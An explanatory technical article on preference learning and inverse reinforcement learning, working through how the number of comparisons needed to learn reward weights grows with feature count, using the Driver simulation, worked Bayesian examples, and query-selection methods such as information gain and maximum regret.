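# How preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning scale with the number of reward weights

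## What are reward weights, and how are they inferred?

Preference learning and inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) work out what a person wants from a machine when nobody can write it down exactly. For example, a self-driving car has to trade speed against comfort and safety, and few passengers could put numbers on those trade-offs. In preference learning, the person looks at pairs of behaviours and picks the better one from each pair, while in IRL the person shows how to do the task. An algorithm then searches for a reward (a score for every possible behaviour) that explains the person's choices or demonstrations.

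Much of the work in robotics simplifies the search for a reward function by describing each behaviour with a list of numbers, called features, and assuming that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The reward weights, usually written w, measure how much each feature matters to the person whose preferences are being learned. Learning what the person wants then means estimating d weights, where d is called the dimension of the problem.

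Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the IRL problem in 2000, in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, and found a difficulty they called degeneracy, which is that a large set of rewards makes the observed behaviour optimal. A reward of zero everywhere is always in this set, because it makes all behaviour equally good. In 2004, in *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Abbeel and Ng gave driving as an example of a task whose trade-offs are hard to write down, and assumed that the expert maximises a linear combination of known features.

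Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) introduced active comparisons for driving in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*. They pointed out that people struggle to demonstrate some behaviours, such as an aggressive driving manoeuvre, and to give a numerical score to a trajectory, meaning one complete behaviour such as a few seconds of driving. Sadigh (2017), in *Safe and Interactive Autonomy*, suggests showing people two trajectories and asking which is safer, instead of asking for a safety rating from 1 to 10. The algorithm chose each pair so that the answer would rule out as much of the space of candidate weights as possible.

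### The Driver simulation

The standard test bed for this line of work is Driver, a two-dimensional simulation, seen from above, in which a car shares a road with another car. It has four features. Bıyık (2022), in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, gives their formulas, each an average over the trajectory:

- **Lane position:** exp(−30·c²), where c is the distance to the nearest lane centre.
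- **Speed:** (v − 1)², where v is the car's speed in the simulator's units.
- **Heading:** cos θ, where θ is the angle between the car's direction and the road's.
- **Other car:** exp(−7x² − 3y²), where x and y are the horizontal and vertical distances to the other car.

The lane feature is 1 for a car that never leaves the centre of its lane, and drops to about 0.74 at a distance of 0.1 from the centre and 0.07 at 0.3. The last feature is near 1 when the two cars overlap and near 0 when they are far apart, so anyone who dislikes collisions gives it a negative weight. A person who wants to travel at the reference speed of 1 also gives the speed feature a negative weight. The reward is linear in the four features, but not in speed or distance.

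*Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (Bıyık and Sadigh, 2018) gives the clearest example of real people's weights. Ten people answered 150 questions about Driver trajectories. Most ended up with similar weights, as expected, since most people agree on what ordinary driving is. Two differed over collisions. One preferred hitting the other car to leaving the road, and the other mistook some collisions for near misses and would accept them to keep up speed.

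### What a choice reveals

Write φ(A) for the list of features of trajectory A. The reward of A is

R(A) = w·φ(A) = w₁φ₁(A) + w₂φ₂(A) + … + w_dφ_d(A).

A person who never makes a mistake prefers trajectory A to trajectory B exactly when w·φ(A) > w·φ(B), or equivalently when w·(φ(A) − φ(B)) > 0. The person's answer therefore depends on the two trajectories only through the difference φ(A) − φ(B), which Bıyık and Sadigh write as ψ.

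This step discards a lot of information about the reward. Adding the same constant to every reward does not change any choice. If both trajectories have the same value on the speed feature, the speed entry of ψ is zero and the answer carries no information about the weight on speed. Multiplying w by a positive number does not change the sign of w·ψ, so people with weights (2, 1) and (4, 2) answer every question identically. Even unlimited perfect answers therefore determine only the direction of w. Bıyık and Sadigh handle this by restricting w to a length of at most 1.

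*Learning Reward Functions from Scale Feedback* (Wilde, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021) describes the error-free case geometrically. Each possible w is a point in a d-dimensional space. An answer divides the space in two along a flat surface through the origin, and the true weights lie on one side. After k answers, the remaining candidates are the points on the correct side of all k surfaces. They form a wedge that narrows with each informative answer.

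Real people do make mistakes, mostly when two options are nearly as good as each other. The Bradley–Terry model captures this by making the chance of a choice a logistic function of the difference in reward:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−w·ψ)).

If A and B have equal rewards, the model gives a 50% chance of choosing A. The chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. The length of w matters in this model because doubling every weight doubles every difference in reward, which makes the answers more consistent. Bıyık represents consistency with a separate multiplier, the rationality coefficient β. The formula uses only the product of β and w, so we cannot tell from choices alone whether a person has strong preferences or answers carefully.

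In *Active Preference Learning using Maximum Regret*, Wilde, Kulić and Smith (2020) use a simpler but probably less realistic error model. They assume that the person gives the right answer with a fixed probability above one half, however similar the two options are.

### One update by hand

Suppose there are only two features, average speed and smallest distance to the other car, in made-up units. There are three possible weight vectors, called hurried, balanced and cautious, each with a prior probability of one third. Trajectory A has features (4, 2) and trajectory B has features (2, 3), so ψ = (2, −1), which means A is faster by 2 and comes closer to the other car by 1. The person chooses B.

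| Candidate | Weights (speed, distance) | w·ψ | Chance of choosing B | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried | (1, 0) | 2.0 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Balanced | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.4 | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Cautious | (0, 1) | −1.0 | 0.73 | 0.58 |

The fourth column comes from the Bradley–Terry formula. Bayes' rule then multiplies each prior probability by the probability of the person's answer under that candidate, and divides by the total so that the results sum to 1. The priors here are equal, so they cancel, and the cautious candidate's probability becomes 0.73/(0.12 + 0.40 + 0.73) = 0.58. The last column is the posterior, the probability distribution over weights after the answer. It serves as the prior for the next question, which assumes that the person's answers are independent given w.

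The hurried candidate is still possible, because the one choice of the slower trajectory might have been a slip, which has a 12% chance under the model. A common single estimate of w is the average of the candidates weighted by their posterior probabilities, which here is about (0.29, 0.84).

The answer reduced entropy, the usual measure of uncertainty, from 1.58 bits to 1.30, a gain of 0.28 bits of information. Wilde and colleagues note that a choice between two options provides at most one bit. This answer provided much less, partly because a person with the balanced weights could have chosen either option. Real weights are continuous, so a table can't list them all. Instead of the three rows in this example, Bıyık and Sadigh used 1,000 random samples from the posterior.

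### What a demonstration adds

Now let the same person drive. Suppose the car can follow only four trajectories: A and B as before, C with features (5, 1), and D with features (1, 4). The person demonstrates D, the slowest one with the widest gap. Bıyık uses the same exponential form for demonstrations as for choices, the probability of a trajectory being proportional to exp(β·R). With β = 1, the chance of demonstrating D is

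exp(w·φ(D)) / [exp(w·φ(A)) + exp(w·φ(B)) + exp(w·φ(C)) + exp(w·φ(D))].

This is 0.01 for the hurried candidate, 0.25 for the balanced one and 0.64 for the cautious one. If we start again from equal priors, the posterior probabilities are 0.01, 0.27 and 0.71. The demonstration removed 0.64 bits of uncertainty, more than twice as much as the comparison did.

The denominator for a comparison sums over the chosen trajectory and one alternative, while for a demonstration it sums over every trajectory the person could have taken. On a real road there are a huge number of these, which makes demonstrations informative but the sum slow to compute.

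All of this assumes that the demonstration is close to what the person wants, and often it isn't. Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, write that good demonstrations are hard to get in robotics, but that comparisons are a very inefficient way to learn a high-dimensional function because the answers are binary. A robot arm with many joints is difficult to steer, even for someone who knows exactly where it should go. In driving, the obstacle may be habit. Bıyık cites a study suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they do, in which case they would dislike a car that learned perfectly from their driving.

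One can also combine demonstrations with comparisons. Bıyık starts with demonstrations, which give a rough idea of all the weights at once, and then asks comparison questions to reduce the remaining uncertainty. In simulations of a lunar lander, a reaching robot arm and Driver, starting with a single demonstration significantly sped up learning from comparisons.

### Three ways to score the result

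Researchers measure success in different ways. Cosine similarity is the cosine of the angle between the learned and true weight vectors, and it equals 1 when they point the same way. Many robotics papers call it "alignment". Regret is the reward, measured with the true weights, that the machine loses by following the best trajectory for the learned weights instead of the best one for the true weights. Prediction accuracy is the share of new comparisons in which the trajectory the person chooses has the higher reward under the learned weights.

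Wilde and colleagues computed regret as a ratio of costs in 2020 and as a difference in rewards in 2021. Cosine similarity and regret both require the true weights, so researchers compute them for simulated people whose weights they set. Prediction accuracy requires only people's answers, so it can also be measured with real people.

The measures can disagree even in the small example. The estimate from the single comparison, (0.29, 0.84), has a cosine similarity of 0.95 with the true weights whether the person is cautious or balanced. If the person is cautious, the estimate correctly picks D as the best of the four trajectories, so regret is zero, and it orders all six pairs of trajectories correctly. If the person is balanced, the best trajectory is A, with a reward of 4.0, but the estimate still picks D, which has a reward of 3.8. The worst trajectory has a reward of 3.6, so the regret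 is half the largest possible regret. The estimate also correctly orders only two of the five pairs on which the balanced person has a preference. The four trajectories have nearly equal rewards for this person, so a modest error in the direction of w is enough to reorder them.

### Why designers want more features

Driver's four features leave out a good deal, including how jerky the ride is and which lane the car ends up in. Bıyık describes an extended version with ten features, which adds the closest approach to the other car, smoothness, distance travelled, and one feature for each of the three possible final lanes. *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning for Adaptable Personalized Autonomous Driving* (2025) separates driving style into comfort, speed, aggressiveness and efficiency, in addition to the core driving task.

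Leaving out a feature prevents the algorithm from learning people's preferences about it and can also distort the weights of the other features. Suppose a passenger rejects a trajectory because the car braked hard. An algorithm that knows only Driver's four features has to attribute the rejection to one of those four, or to chance. Wilde and colleagues say that people may depart from the choice model partly because they are considering features it lacks. In *Preference-based Learning of Reward Function Features*, Katz, Maleki and colleagues (2021) took the hand-written features for a driving scenario and added one that a neural network learned from the comparisons themselves. The resulting reward predicted people's choices better, which is some direct evidence that omitting features matters.

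Feature lists also grow because weights can only scale features, not change the values fixed inside them. Driver's speed feature, (v − 1)², assumes a preferred speed of 1. A person who prefers some other speed s needs a penalty on (v − s)², which expands to v² − 2sv + s². The constant s² doesn't affect any choice, but v² and v now need separate weights, so allowing the preferred speed to vary raises d from four to five.

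*Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (Bıyık, Huynh and colleagues, 2020) replaces the weighted sum with a Gaussian process, which fits a flexible curve to the data. The paper tests this on a robot playing a kind of mini-golf with eight targets, each worth a different amount to the player. Under a linear reward, the best shot always lay near a corner of the area the robot could reach, whatever the weights, so a linear reward could not represent a preference for a target in the middle. After 15 questions, the Gaussian process predicted people's choices significantly better than the linear model. Because the Gaussian process is computationally demanding, the paper assumes a small number of features.

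Designers who keep the weighted sum usually make it more flexible by adding features. For a robot that serves drinks, Bıyık lists separate features for orange juice, water and milk, because a single number could not represent the choice of drink. For a robot that puts a banana on a shelf, he lists thirteen features. Four of them have the form y(1 − y), where y is a quantity such as the robot's speed on a scale from 0 to 1. This term peaks at one half and is included only so that the weighted sum can favour a middling value of y.

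## How many comparisons does each added feature cost?

Each added feature brings one more weight to estimate from people's answers. Estimating it takes the fewest comparisons when the person answering never makes a mistake, and more when the answers are noisy or the features are correlated.

### Answers without mistakes

A comparison has two possible outcomes, so k answers can separate at most 2^k candidate weight vectors. The number of candidates depends on the precision one wants. Let ε be the distance allowed between the learned and true weight vectors when both have length 1. Hsu and Mazumdar (2023), in *On the sample complexity of parameter estimation in logistic regression*, include a short proof that the unit sphere in d dimensions has room for (1/ε)^(d−1) directions, no two of them closer than ε. Telling these directions apart takes

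k ≥ (d − 1)·log₂(1/ε)

answers. The formula has d − 1 in it, not d, because error-free choices reveal only the direction of w. A precision of ε = 0.1 corresponds to a cosine similarity of 0.995, and costs 3.3 bits for each of the d − 1 dimensions.

Suppose a person will answer only ten questions, and each answer cuts the region of remaining candidates in half. After ten answers, the region has 1/1,024 of its original volume, regardless of the number of weights. But the volume is a product of d − 1 widths, so the typical width shrinks only by a factor of 1,024^(1/(d−1)).

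| Weights | Fewest answers for ε = 0.1 | Shrinkage in width after ten halvings |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10-fold |
| 12 | 37 | 1.9-fold |
| 19 | 60 | 1.5-fold |

With 19 weights, the region can be wide in 18 directions, so ten cuts are too few to halve its width in every one of them.

These figures are minimums, and a question can easily yield less than one bit, as the hand-worked comparison did with 0.28 bits. Still, someone who can design the questions freely can get fairly close to them. In *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries*, Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik (2024) assume that the weights are nonnegative and sum to 1, which leaves d − 1 axes, and run a binary search along each. Each question cuts the region of remaining candidates at its midpoint along the current axis. The search stops when the region fits in a cube whose centre is within ε of every point in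 the cube.

The number of questions grows as d·log(√d/ε). The √d appears because errors on separate axes add up, so each axis needs a precision of about ε/√d. If the region starts with width 1 along every axis, reaching an error of ε = 0.1 takes 12 questions with 4 weights, 55 with 12 and 90 with 19.

This works only if one can construct a pair of trajectories with any desired feature difference. In a simulation such as Driver that is often impossible, because a car can hardly change its speed without changing its distance to the other car. *Active and passive learning of linear separators under log-concave distributions* (Balcan and Long, 2012) gives a method that avoids this assumption by picking questions from a large random pool and asking only about pairs that the current weights rate as nearly equal. To get a share ε of new comparisons wrong, the method needs on the order of d·log(1/ε)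 answers for a broad family of feature distributions that includes the normal distribution. The paper proves that no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor. For these distributions, ε is roughly proportional to the angle between the learned and true weights.

A passive learner, which takes random questions as they come, needs more comparisons because most random questions become useless as learning proceeds. If the features are normally distributed and two candidate weight vectors differ by an angle of 0.1 radians, they imply different answers to only about 3% of random questions. Ge and colleagues, and Balcan and Long, both put the number of comparisons on the order of (d + log(1/δ))/ε, where δ is the accepted chance of failure.

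Ignoring constants, the active learner needs about log₂(1/ε) comparisons per weight and the passive learner about 1/ε. That is 3.3 against 10 at ε = 0.1, and 6.6 against 100 at ε = 0.01. So without noise, choosing the questions greatly reduces the number of comparisons needed for high precision, but the total still grows in proportion to the number of weights, d.

The passive bound also applies only to predicting answers. Ge and colleagues show that random questions may never reveal the weights, even without noise. If one option in every pair is better on every feature, everyone with non-negative weights gives the same answers, so a learner can predict every answer correctly without learning anything about w.

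### Answers with mistakes

For noisy answers, Yao, He and Gastpar (2025), in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning*, take as their benchmark a rate that earlier work had established. With n comparisons and d weights, the minimax squared error is Θ(d/n). "Minimax" means the error of the best possible method on the weight vector that is hardest for it, and Θ means that d/n is correct up to constant factors in both directions. Going from 4 weights to 12 therefore takes three times as many comparisons for the same error, and going to 19 takes 4.75 times as many. (If only k of the weights differ from zero, the rate improves to k·log(d/k)/n.)

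The squared error in this result is not the squared distance between the learned weights ŵ and the true weights w. It is the average of

((ŵ − w)·ψ)²

over the comparisons asked, where ψ is again the difference in features between the two trajectories. In other words, it is the average squared mistake in the predicted reward differences. The feature covariance matrix, which is the average of ψψᵀ over the same comparisons, determines how much each error in the weights counts. Suppose the trajectories in a typical question differ by 2 in speed and by 0.01 in heading. An error of 1 in the speed weight then adds 4 to the squared error, while an equally large error in the heading weight adds 0.0001. A method can thus achieve the d/n rate and know next to nothing about heading.

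The Cramér–Rao bound covers the weights themselves. It gives the smallest variance that any unbiased estimate can have, meaning any estimate that is right on average. The bound uses Fisher information, which measures how sharply the probability of an answer changes when the weights change. For one Bradley–Terry answer, with probability p of choosing trajectory A, it is the matrix

p(1 − p)·ψψᵀ.

Information from separate questions adds up, so let J be the total over n questions. The factor p(1 − p) is at most 1/4, which it reaches when the two options tie. The diagonal entries of ψψᵀ sum to the squared length of ψ. So if no question has a feature difference longer than L, the diagonal entries of J sum to at most nL²/4.

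Now let λ₁, …, λ_d be the eigenvalues of J, which are the amounts of information along d perpendicular directions. They have the same sum as the diagonal entries. By the Cramér–Rao bound, the total variance of the d estimated weights is at least

1/λ₁ + 1/λ₂ + … + 1/λ_d.

When numbers have a fixed sum, the sum of their reciprocals is smallest if they are all equal. Each λ is then at most nL²/(4d), which gives

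total variance ≥ d × 4d/(nL²) = 4d²/(nL²).

One factor of d comes from adding up d variances. The other comes from dividing a limited amount of information among d directions.

Whether the number of comparisons grows as d² depends on how L changes as features are added. The table gives the minimum number of comparisons needed for a total variance of 0.1, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.95 between the estimated and true weight vectors when the true vector has length 1.

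| Weights | Comparisons if L stays at 2 | Comparisons if L² = d |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 160 | 160 |
| 12 | 1,440 | 480 |
| 19 | 3,610 | 760 |

If L² grows with d, each added feature requires 40 more comparisons, no matter how many features there already are. If L is fixed, the fifth feature requires 90 more comparisons and the nineteenth requires 370 more.

L² grows with d when the new features vary independently of the old ones and on the same scale. Two random trajectories then differ in more ways, so each answer gives information about more weights, and the variance of each weight does not depend on d. L stays fixed when software rescales every feature vector to a standard length, or when new features only divide up a difference the old ones already measured. Real feature lists probably fall in between, because a car has only a few controls and all its features depend on them.

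Ranking a set of essays is the same problem as learning weights when each essay has its own feature, equal to 1 for that essay and 0 for the rest. Each comparison involves two essays, so L stays fixed at √2 however many essays there are. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 101 datasets suggesting that about ten comparisons per item are generally enough for a reliable ranking, so the total number of comparisons grows in proportion to d rather than d². The total variance still rises as items are added, but so does the total spread of the true scores, and the ranking's reliability depends on the variance relative to that spread.

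The same applies to reward weights. The table fixes the length of w at 1, so a longer list of features divides the same total importance among more of them. If each new feature matters as much to the person as the old ones did, |w|² grows with d, and the number of comparisons needed to keep the cosine similarity constant is proportional to d even when L is fixed. The d² law is therefore most relevant to long lists of features, most of which matter little.

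The d/n rate and the d² law are consistent. Ge and colleagues convert the weighted squared error into an ordinary one by dividing it by the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix. The matrix's eigenvalues sum to at most L², so the smallest is at most L²/d. Dividing d/n by L²/d gives d²/(nL²).

The Cramér–Rao bound is of little use when there are few answers. For 19 weights, ten answers and L = 2, it gives a total variance of at least 36, but the squared distance between two weight vectors of length at most 1 can never exceed 4. Bayesian methods are biased because they also rely on the prior, and this keeps their errors to a reasonable size. This reliance also means that after ten or twenty questions about 19 weights, the posterior still depends heavily on the prior.

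### How much can choosing the questions still help?

The bound holds however the questions are picked, so even a perfect selection rule cannot beat 4d²/(nL²). Active learning therefore needs more than the logarithmic number of comparisons that was enough with error-free answers.

To see why, suppose L = 2 and two candidate sets of weights remain, 0.1 apart. The most useful question compares two trajectories, A and B, where the first set gives A a reward 0.1 higher than B and the second gives B a reward 0.1 higher than A. A person with the first set of weights would choose A 52.5% of the time, and a person with the second would choose it 47.5% of the time. Without noise, one answer would be enough to tell which set is right, but with this much noise it would take about 1,100 answers to tell with 95% confidence, assuming that repeated answers are independent.

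Ge and colleagues handle noise this way, repeating each question and taking the majority answer. With Bradley–Terry noise, the number of repetitions they need grows as d/ε². Their search has about d axes, so the total number of comparisons grows as d²/ε², apart from logarithmic factors. (Their theorem states only the number of repetitions, but the proof also includes the factor of d from the axes.) For a fixed L, the Cramér–Rao bound also grows as d², so a better method could save a constant or logarithmic factor but not a power of d.

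To compare that with asking at random, we can use Hsu and Mazumdar's work, which gives the number of random questions needed at every noise level when features are normally distributed. Their β is the length of the weight vector, so a larger β means more consistent answers.

| Consistency | Answers needed, up to constants and logarithms | With 12 weights and ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| β below 1 | d/(β²ε²) | 4,800 at β = 0.5 |
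| β between 1 and 1/ε | d/(βε²) | 240 at β = 5 |
| β above 1/ε | d/ε | 120 at β = 20 |

All three formulas are proportional to d. This fits the calculation above, because the squared length of ψ averages d when there are d independent features with variance 1.

Fisher information limits how much choosing the questions could reduce the number of answers needed here. Random questions are often too easy, with p(1 − p) well below its maximum of 1/4. For normally distributed features, its average is 0.207 at β = 1, 0.075 at β = 5 and 0.039 at β = 10. A learner who asked only tied questions of the same length would therefore need fewer answers to learn the direction of w, by a factor of 1.2 at β = 1, 3.3 at β = 5 and 6.4 at β = 10. These factors don't depend on d. The reduction is smaller for an actual learner, which has to know the weights to find the ties.

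So active selection helps most with consistent people, especially early on. While the candidates still disagree by several units of reward, a consistent person makes almost no errors, so each answer can remove nearly half of the candidates. Selection can also favor pairs with larger feature differences. When a pair is tied, doubling the length of ψ cuts the required number of answers to a quarter, although the trajectories a car can drive limit how long ψ can get.

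Reacting to earlier answers may not be necessary. In *Provable Reward-Agnostic Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Zhan, Uehara and colleagues (2024) choose all their questions before the person answers any. Each new pair has a large feature difference in the directions that earlier pairs covered least. They prove that on the order of κ²d²/ε² answers are enough for near-optimal behaviour, where ε is now the regret. This is an upper bound, and the number actually needed may be much lower, especially because of κ. The value of κ is the maximum of 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 if all options tie, 22 if rewards can differ by 3, and 405 if they can differ by 6.

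A similar debate concerns measuring a signal with noisy sensors, which return numbers instead of choices. *On the Fundamental Limits of Adaptive Sensing* (2011) proves that, in the worst case, adaptive measurements outperform fixed ones by at most about a logarithmic factor. But *Constrained adaptive sensing* (2015) points out that the worst case consists of signals too faint to locate. If only k of a signal's d entries are nonzero, and these are strong enough to find, a simple adaptive scheme can reduce the error by a factor of about (d/k)·log d. With 1,000 entries and 10 nonzero ones, that is a factor of almost 700. Adaptive questions might bring a similar gain when a person cares strongly about a few features out of many, but these results do not carry over directly to comparisons.

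In simulated rankings, Jayasinghe and colleagues found that the best selection rule depended on the noise. At low and moderate noise, choosing the pair with the most uncertain outcome recovered the ranking best. At the highest noise level, a rule designed to spread the estimated scores apart did better. They also warn that adaptive selection makes the data dependent, because each answer influences which pair comes next. This can bias the estimates, and convergence proofs for independent data do not apply. They therefore mix in some random pairs, which is enough to prove that their estimates converge.

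### Features that move together

The minimum of 4d²/(nL²) requires questions that spread their information evenly over all directions. Correlated features make that impossible.

Take two features whose differences both have variance 1 and whose correlation is ρ, and suppose that p(1 − p) has about the same value c in every question. After n questions the Fisher information is

J = nc × [1, ρ; ρ, 1],

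where the semicolon separates the rows of the matrix. Its inverse is

J⁻¹ = 1/(nc(1 − ρ²)) × [1, −ρ; −ρ, 1].

The diagonal entries of the inverse are the smallest possible variances of the two weights. With uncorrelated features they would be 1/(nc), so the correlation multiplies them by 1/(1 − ρ²), which statisticians call the variance inflation factor. It is 1.3 for a correlation of 0.5, 5.3 for 0.9 and 50 for 0.99. At a correlation of 0.9, learning each weight as well as with uncorrelated features takes more than five times as many comparisons.

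Correlation between two features makes their weights harder to estimate in only one direction. At ρ = 0.9, the variance in the direction where one weight rises and the other falls is ten times what it would be without correlation, while the variance in the direction where both rise together is about half what it would be. Suppose the faster car also comes closer to the other car in nearly every question. We soon learn from the answers that the person dislikes fast, close driving, but we need very many answers to learn whether they dislike the speed or the closeness.

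With more than two features, the inflation factor for a feature's weight is 1/(1 − R²), where R² is the share of that feature's variation that the other features together can predict. Adding a feature never lowers R² for the existing features, and it can raise it, which makes their weights harder to learn.

Checking correlations pair by pair can miss redundancy among three or more features. The ten-feature version of Driver has one feature for each of the three possible final lanes. If the car always ends up in exactly one of them, the three features sum to 1 for every trajectory, so any two determine the third. When all three lanes are equally likely, the correlation between any two lane features is only −0.5, yet each lane feature has an R² of 1 and infinite inflation. Adding 10 to all three lane weights would not change any choice, so no number of comparisons can determine these weights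 without a prior or some other convention.

This does not harm predictions as long as new comparisons have the same correlations as the old ones. An error that adds the same amount to all three lane weights cancels out when two trajectories are compared. For the same reason, Yao and colleagues' lower bound for sparse weights depends on the rank of the feature covariance matrix (the number of directions in which the feature differences vary) rather than on d. Predictions can become unreliable when the correlations change. For example, training data in which fast cars always drive close to others and slow cars always keep their distance gives little basis for evaluating a fast car on an empty road.

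### Margins and connectivity

Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, prove a bound on prediction accuracy that takes such gaps into account. They call the true difference in reward between two options the margin. A learned reward orders a pair correctly whenever its error on this difference is smaller than the margin, so a pair with a large margin can be ordered correctly despite a large error. The size of these errors depends on connectivity, which measures how well the training comparisons cover the differences that matter in the test data. For a linear reward, connectivity is essentially the smallest eigenvalue of the feature covariance matrix, which correlated features push towards zero.

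In simplified form, their bound is

accuracy ≥ (share of test pairs with a margin of at least k) − C/(k²·connectivity),

and one may choose whichever k gives the best result. C grows with the complexity of the reward and shrinks as the number of comparisons increases. A small k lets almost every pair count in the first term but makes the second term large. If most pairs are nearly tied, no choice of k gives a good guarantee. Ge and colleagues give an extreme example, in which every question repeats one nearly tied pair, and the number of answers needed to learn the right order can be astronomically large.

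Pukdee and colleagues tested the two factors on synthetic data with 16 items. To isolate the margin, they replaced the true scores with evenly spaced ones in the same order, which raised accuracy substantially when data were scarce. Accuracy was reliably poor when connectivity was low, but high connectivity did not guarantee good accuracy. This is expected from a worst-case bound, since a gap in coverage does no harm if the person's actual weights don't depend on what is missing. Choosing comparisons to raise connectivity helped only when the margins were already large enough.

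They also trained four linear reward models, each on 10,000 comparisons from a different real preference dataset, using features from the language model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They tested all four on comparisons from one of the datasets, UltraFeedback.

| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (×10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
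| SHP | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP has the smallest margins, yet it beats both safety-focused datasets, plausibly because its connectivity is much higher. However, PKU-SafeRLHF does slightly better than HH-RLHF despite having lower connectivity and slightly smaller margins. Four datasets are also very few, and the best-performing one had the advantage of coming from the same source as the test data. The experiment does show how far prediction can get without precise weights, since Llama has 4,096 features and these models had fewer than three comparisons per weight.

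Widening the margins can reduce connectivity. *Reward Learning from Best-of-N Preference Data* (Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar, 2026) studies a common way of making comparisons, in which N responses are generated and the best is paired with another. A larger N widens the margins but concentrates the comparisons on the few best responses, which reduces connectivity. In the paper's synthetic tests, large N did better when there were few comparisons, but with 131,072 comparisons, N = 2 was up to 10 percentage points more accurate than N = 8.

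On real prompts, 2,048 pairs with N = 16 gave the same accuracy as 8,192 pairs with N = 2, and the paper recommends a large N when human answers are scarce. This fourfold reduction doesn't include the work of finding the best of the 16 responses for each pair. If a person does this with a knockout tournament, comparing two at a time, it takes 15 comparisons per pair, or about 30,000 for the 2,048 pairs. A large N therefore saves answers only if people can pick out the best of 16 at a glance, which may be possible with images but is much harder with driving trajectories that each take several seconds to watch.

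## How are informative questions chosen, and why does this get harder?

Active query selection tries to save people's time by choosing each question based on the answers so far. Finding the best sequence of questions is computationally intractable, so the usual methods look only one step ahead. They score every candidate question, select the one with the highest score, update the posterior with the answer, and repeat. The methods differ in how they score the questions.

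### Volume removal

Sadigh and colleagues introduced a score called volume removal. Let p̄ be the probability that the person chooses trajectory A over B, averaged over the posterior. When the person does choose A, Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each weight vector by its chance of producing that answer. Before rescaling, the total falls from 1 to p̄, so the answer has removed a volume of 1 − p̄. An answer of B removes p̄. The score is the volume that the question is sure to remove, whatever the answer:

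volume score = min(p̄, 1 − p̄).

It is highest, at 1/2, when both answers are equally likely. If people never made mistakes, such a question would rule out half of the candidates.

With noisy answers, p̄ can also equal 1/2 because the person can't tell the two options apart. In *Asking Easy Questions*, Bıyık, Palan and colleagues (2019) prove that showing the same trajectory twice is an optimal question under volume removal. Every weight vector gives a 50% chance of choosing either copy, so the answer gives no information about the weights, yet the question gets the highest possible score. They argue that volume removal has worked in practice only because the search for the best question usually gets stuck at a local optimum before it finds this one.

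Volume removal can also choose questions that are nearly impossible to answer. Suppose a robot knows only that a person wants it to reach for a plate at a speed between 0 and 10 metres per second. It may ask whether 4.9 or 5.1 is better because the answer would halve the range, but the person would struggle to see any difference between the two motions.

### Information gain

Bıyık and colleagues replace volume with the expected reduction in entropy, which for a comparison can be written as

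information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_w).

Here p_w is the chance that a person with weights w chooses A, the average is over the posterior, and H(p) = −p·log₂p − (1 − p)·log₂(1 − p). H(p̄) measures the uncertainty in the algorithm's prediction of the answer, and the subtracted term measures how unsure the person would be. Two identical trajectories score 1 − 1 = 0, the lowest possible value.

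The passenger who chose B over A in the hand-worked update illustrates the difference. After that choice, the posterior probabilities were 0.10 for the hurried weights, 0.32 for the balanced ones and 0.58 for the cautious ones. The table scores two possible next questions and the useless one. Its middle columns give the chance that the passenger chooses the option named first.

| Question | Hurried | Balanced | Cautious | p̄ | Volume score | Information gain |
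|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C or D? | 0.98 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.36 bits |
| A or C? | 0.27 | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.63 | 0.37 | 0.06 bits |
| A or A? | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 bits |

For "C or D?", the algorithm's uncertainty is 0.858 bits and the person's expected uncertainty is 0.494 bits, so the expected information gain is 0.364 bits, the highest of the six possible pairs. C is the fastest trajectory and D the slowest, so a hurried or a cautious person would answer with little hesitation. Volume removal ranks the three questions in the opposite order.

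Information gain takes about as long to compute as volume removal. In simulations of four tasks, including Driver, information gain needed fewer answers to learn the weights. The simulated people also made far fewer mistakes than with volume removal, and slightly fewer than with random questions.

Bıyık and colleagues then tested both scores with people, 15 in two simulations and 12 with a physical robot. Each person answered 15 questions from each method in random order, without knowing which method produced them. Participants found the information-gain questions easier, and those in the simulations preferred the behaviour learned from these questions. The information-gain score can also determine when to stop asking. If each question is given a penalty in the same units as information, the algorithm should stop when no remaining question's expected information gain exceeds its penalty.

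### Choosing questions by their effect on behaviour

Information gain counts all uncertainty about the weights equally, even when it makes no difference to what the machine does. Wilde and colleagues drew 3,000 random weight vectors for Driver and found that their errors in the weights were spread evenly, while the errors in the resulting behaviour fell into a few clusters. Many different weights produce nearly the same driving, so a question that distinguishes between them is wasted if the goal is only good driving.

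Their alternative, maximum regret, starts by sampling a set of weight vectors and finding the best trajectory for each. For every two vectors u and v, it computes

P(u) · P(v) · [regret if u is true but the car follows v's trajectory + regret if v is true but the car follows u's].

The person then compares the pair of trajectories with the highest score. Both are plausible given the answers so far, and confusing them would be a serious mistake.

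In the example, the best trajectory is C for the hurried candidate, A for the balanced one and D for the cautious one. With regret measured as a difference in rewards, "C or D?" scores 0.095 × 0.584 × (4 + 3) = 0.39, and "A or D?" scores 0.321 × 0.584 × (0.2 + 2) = 0.41. Maximum regret selects "A or D?" because the hurried candidate has become unlikely.

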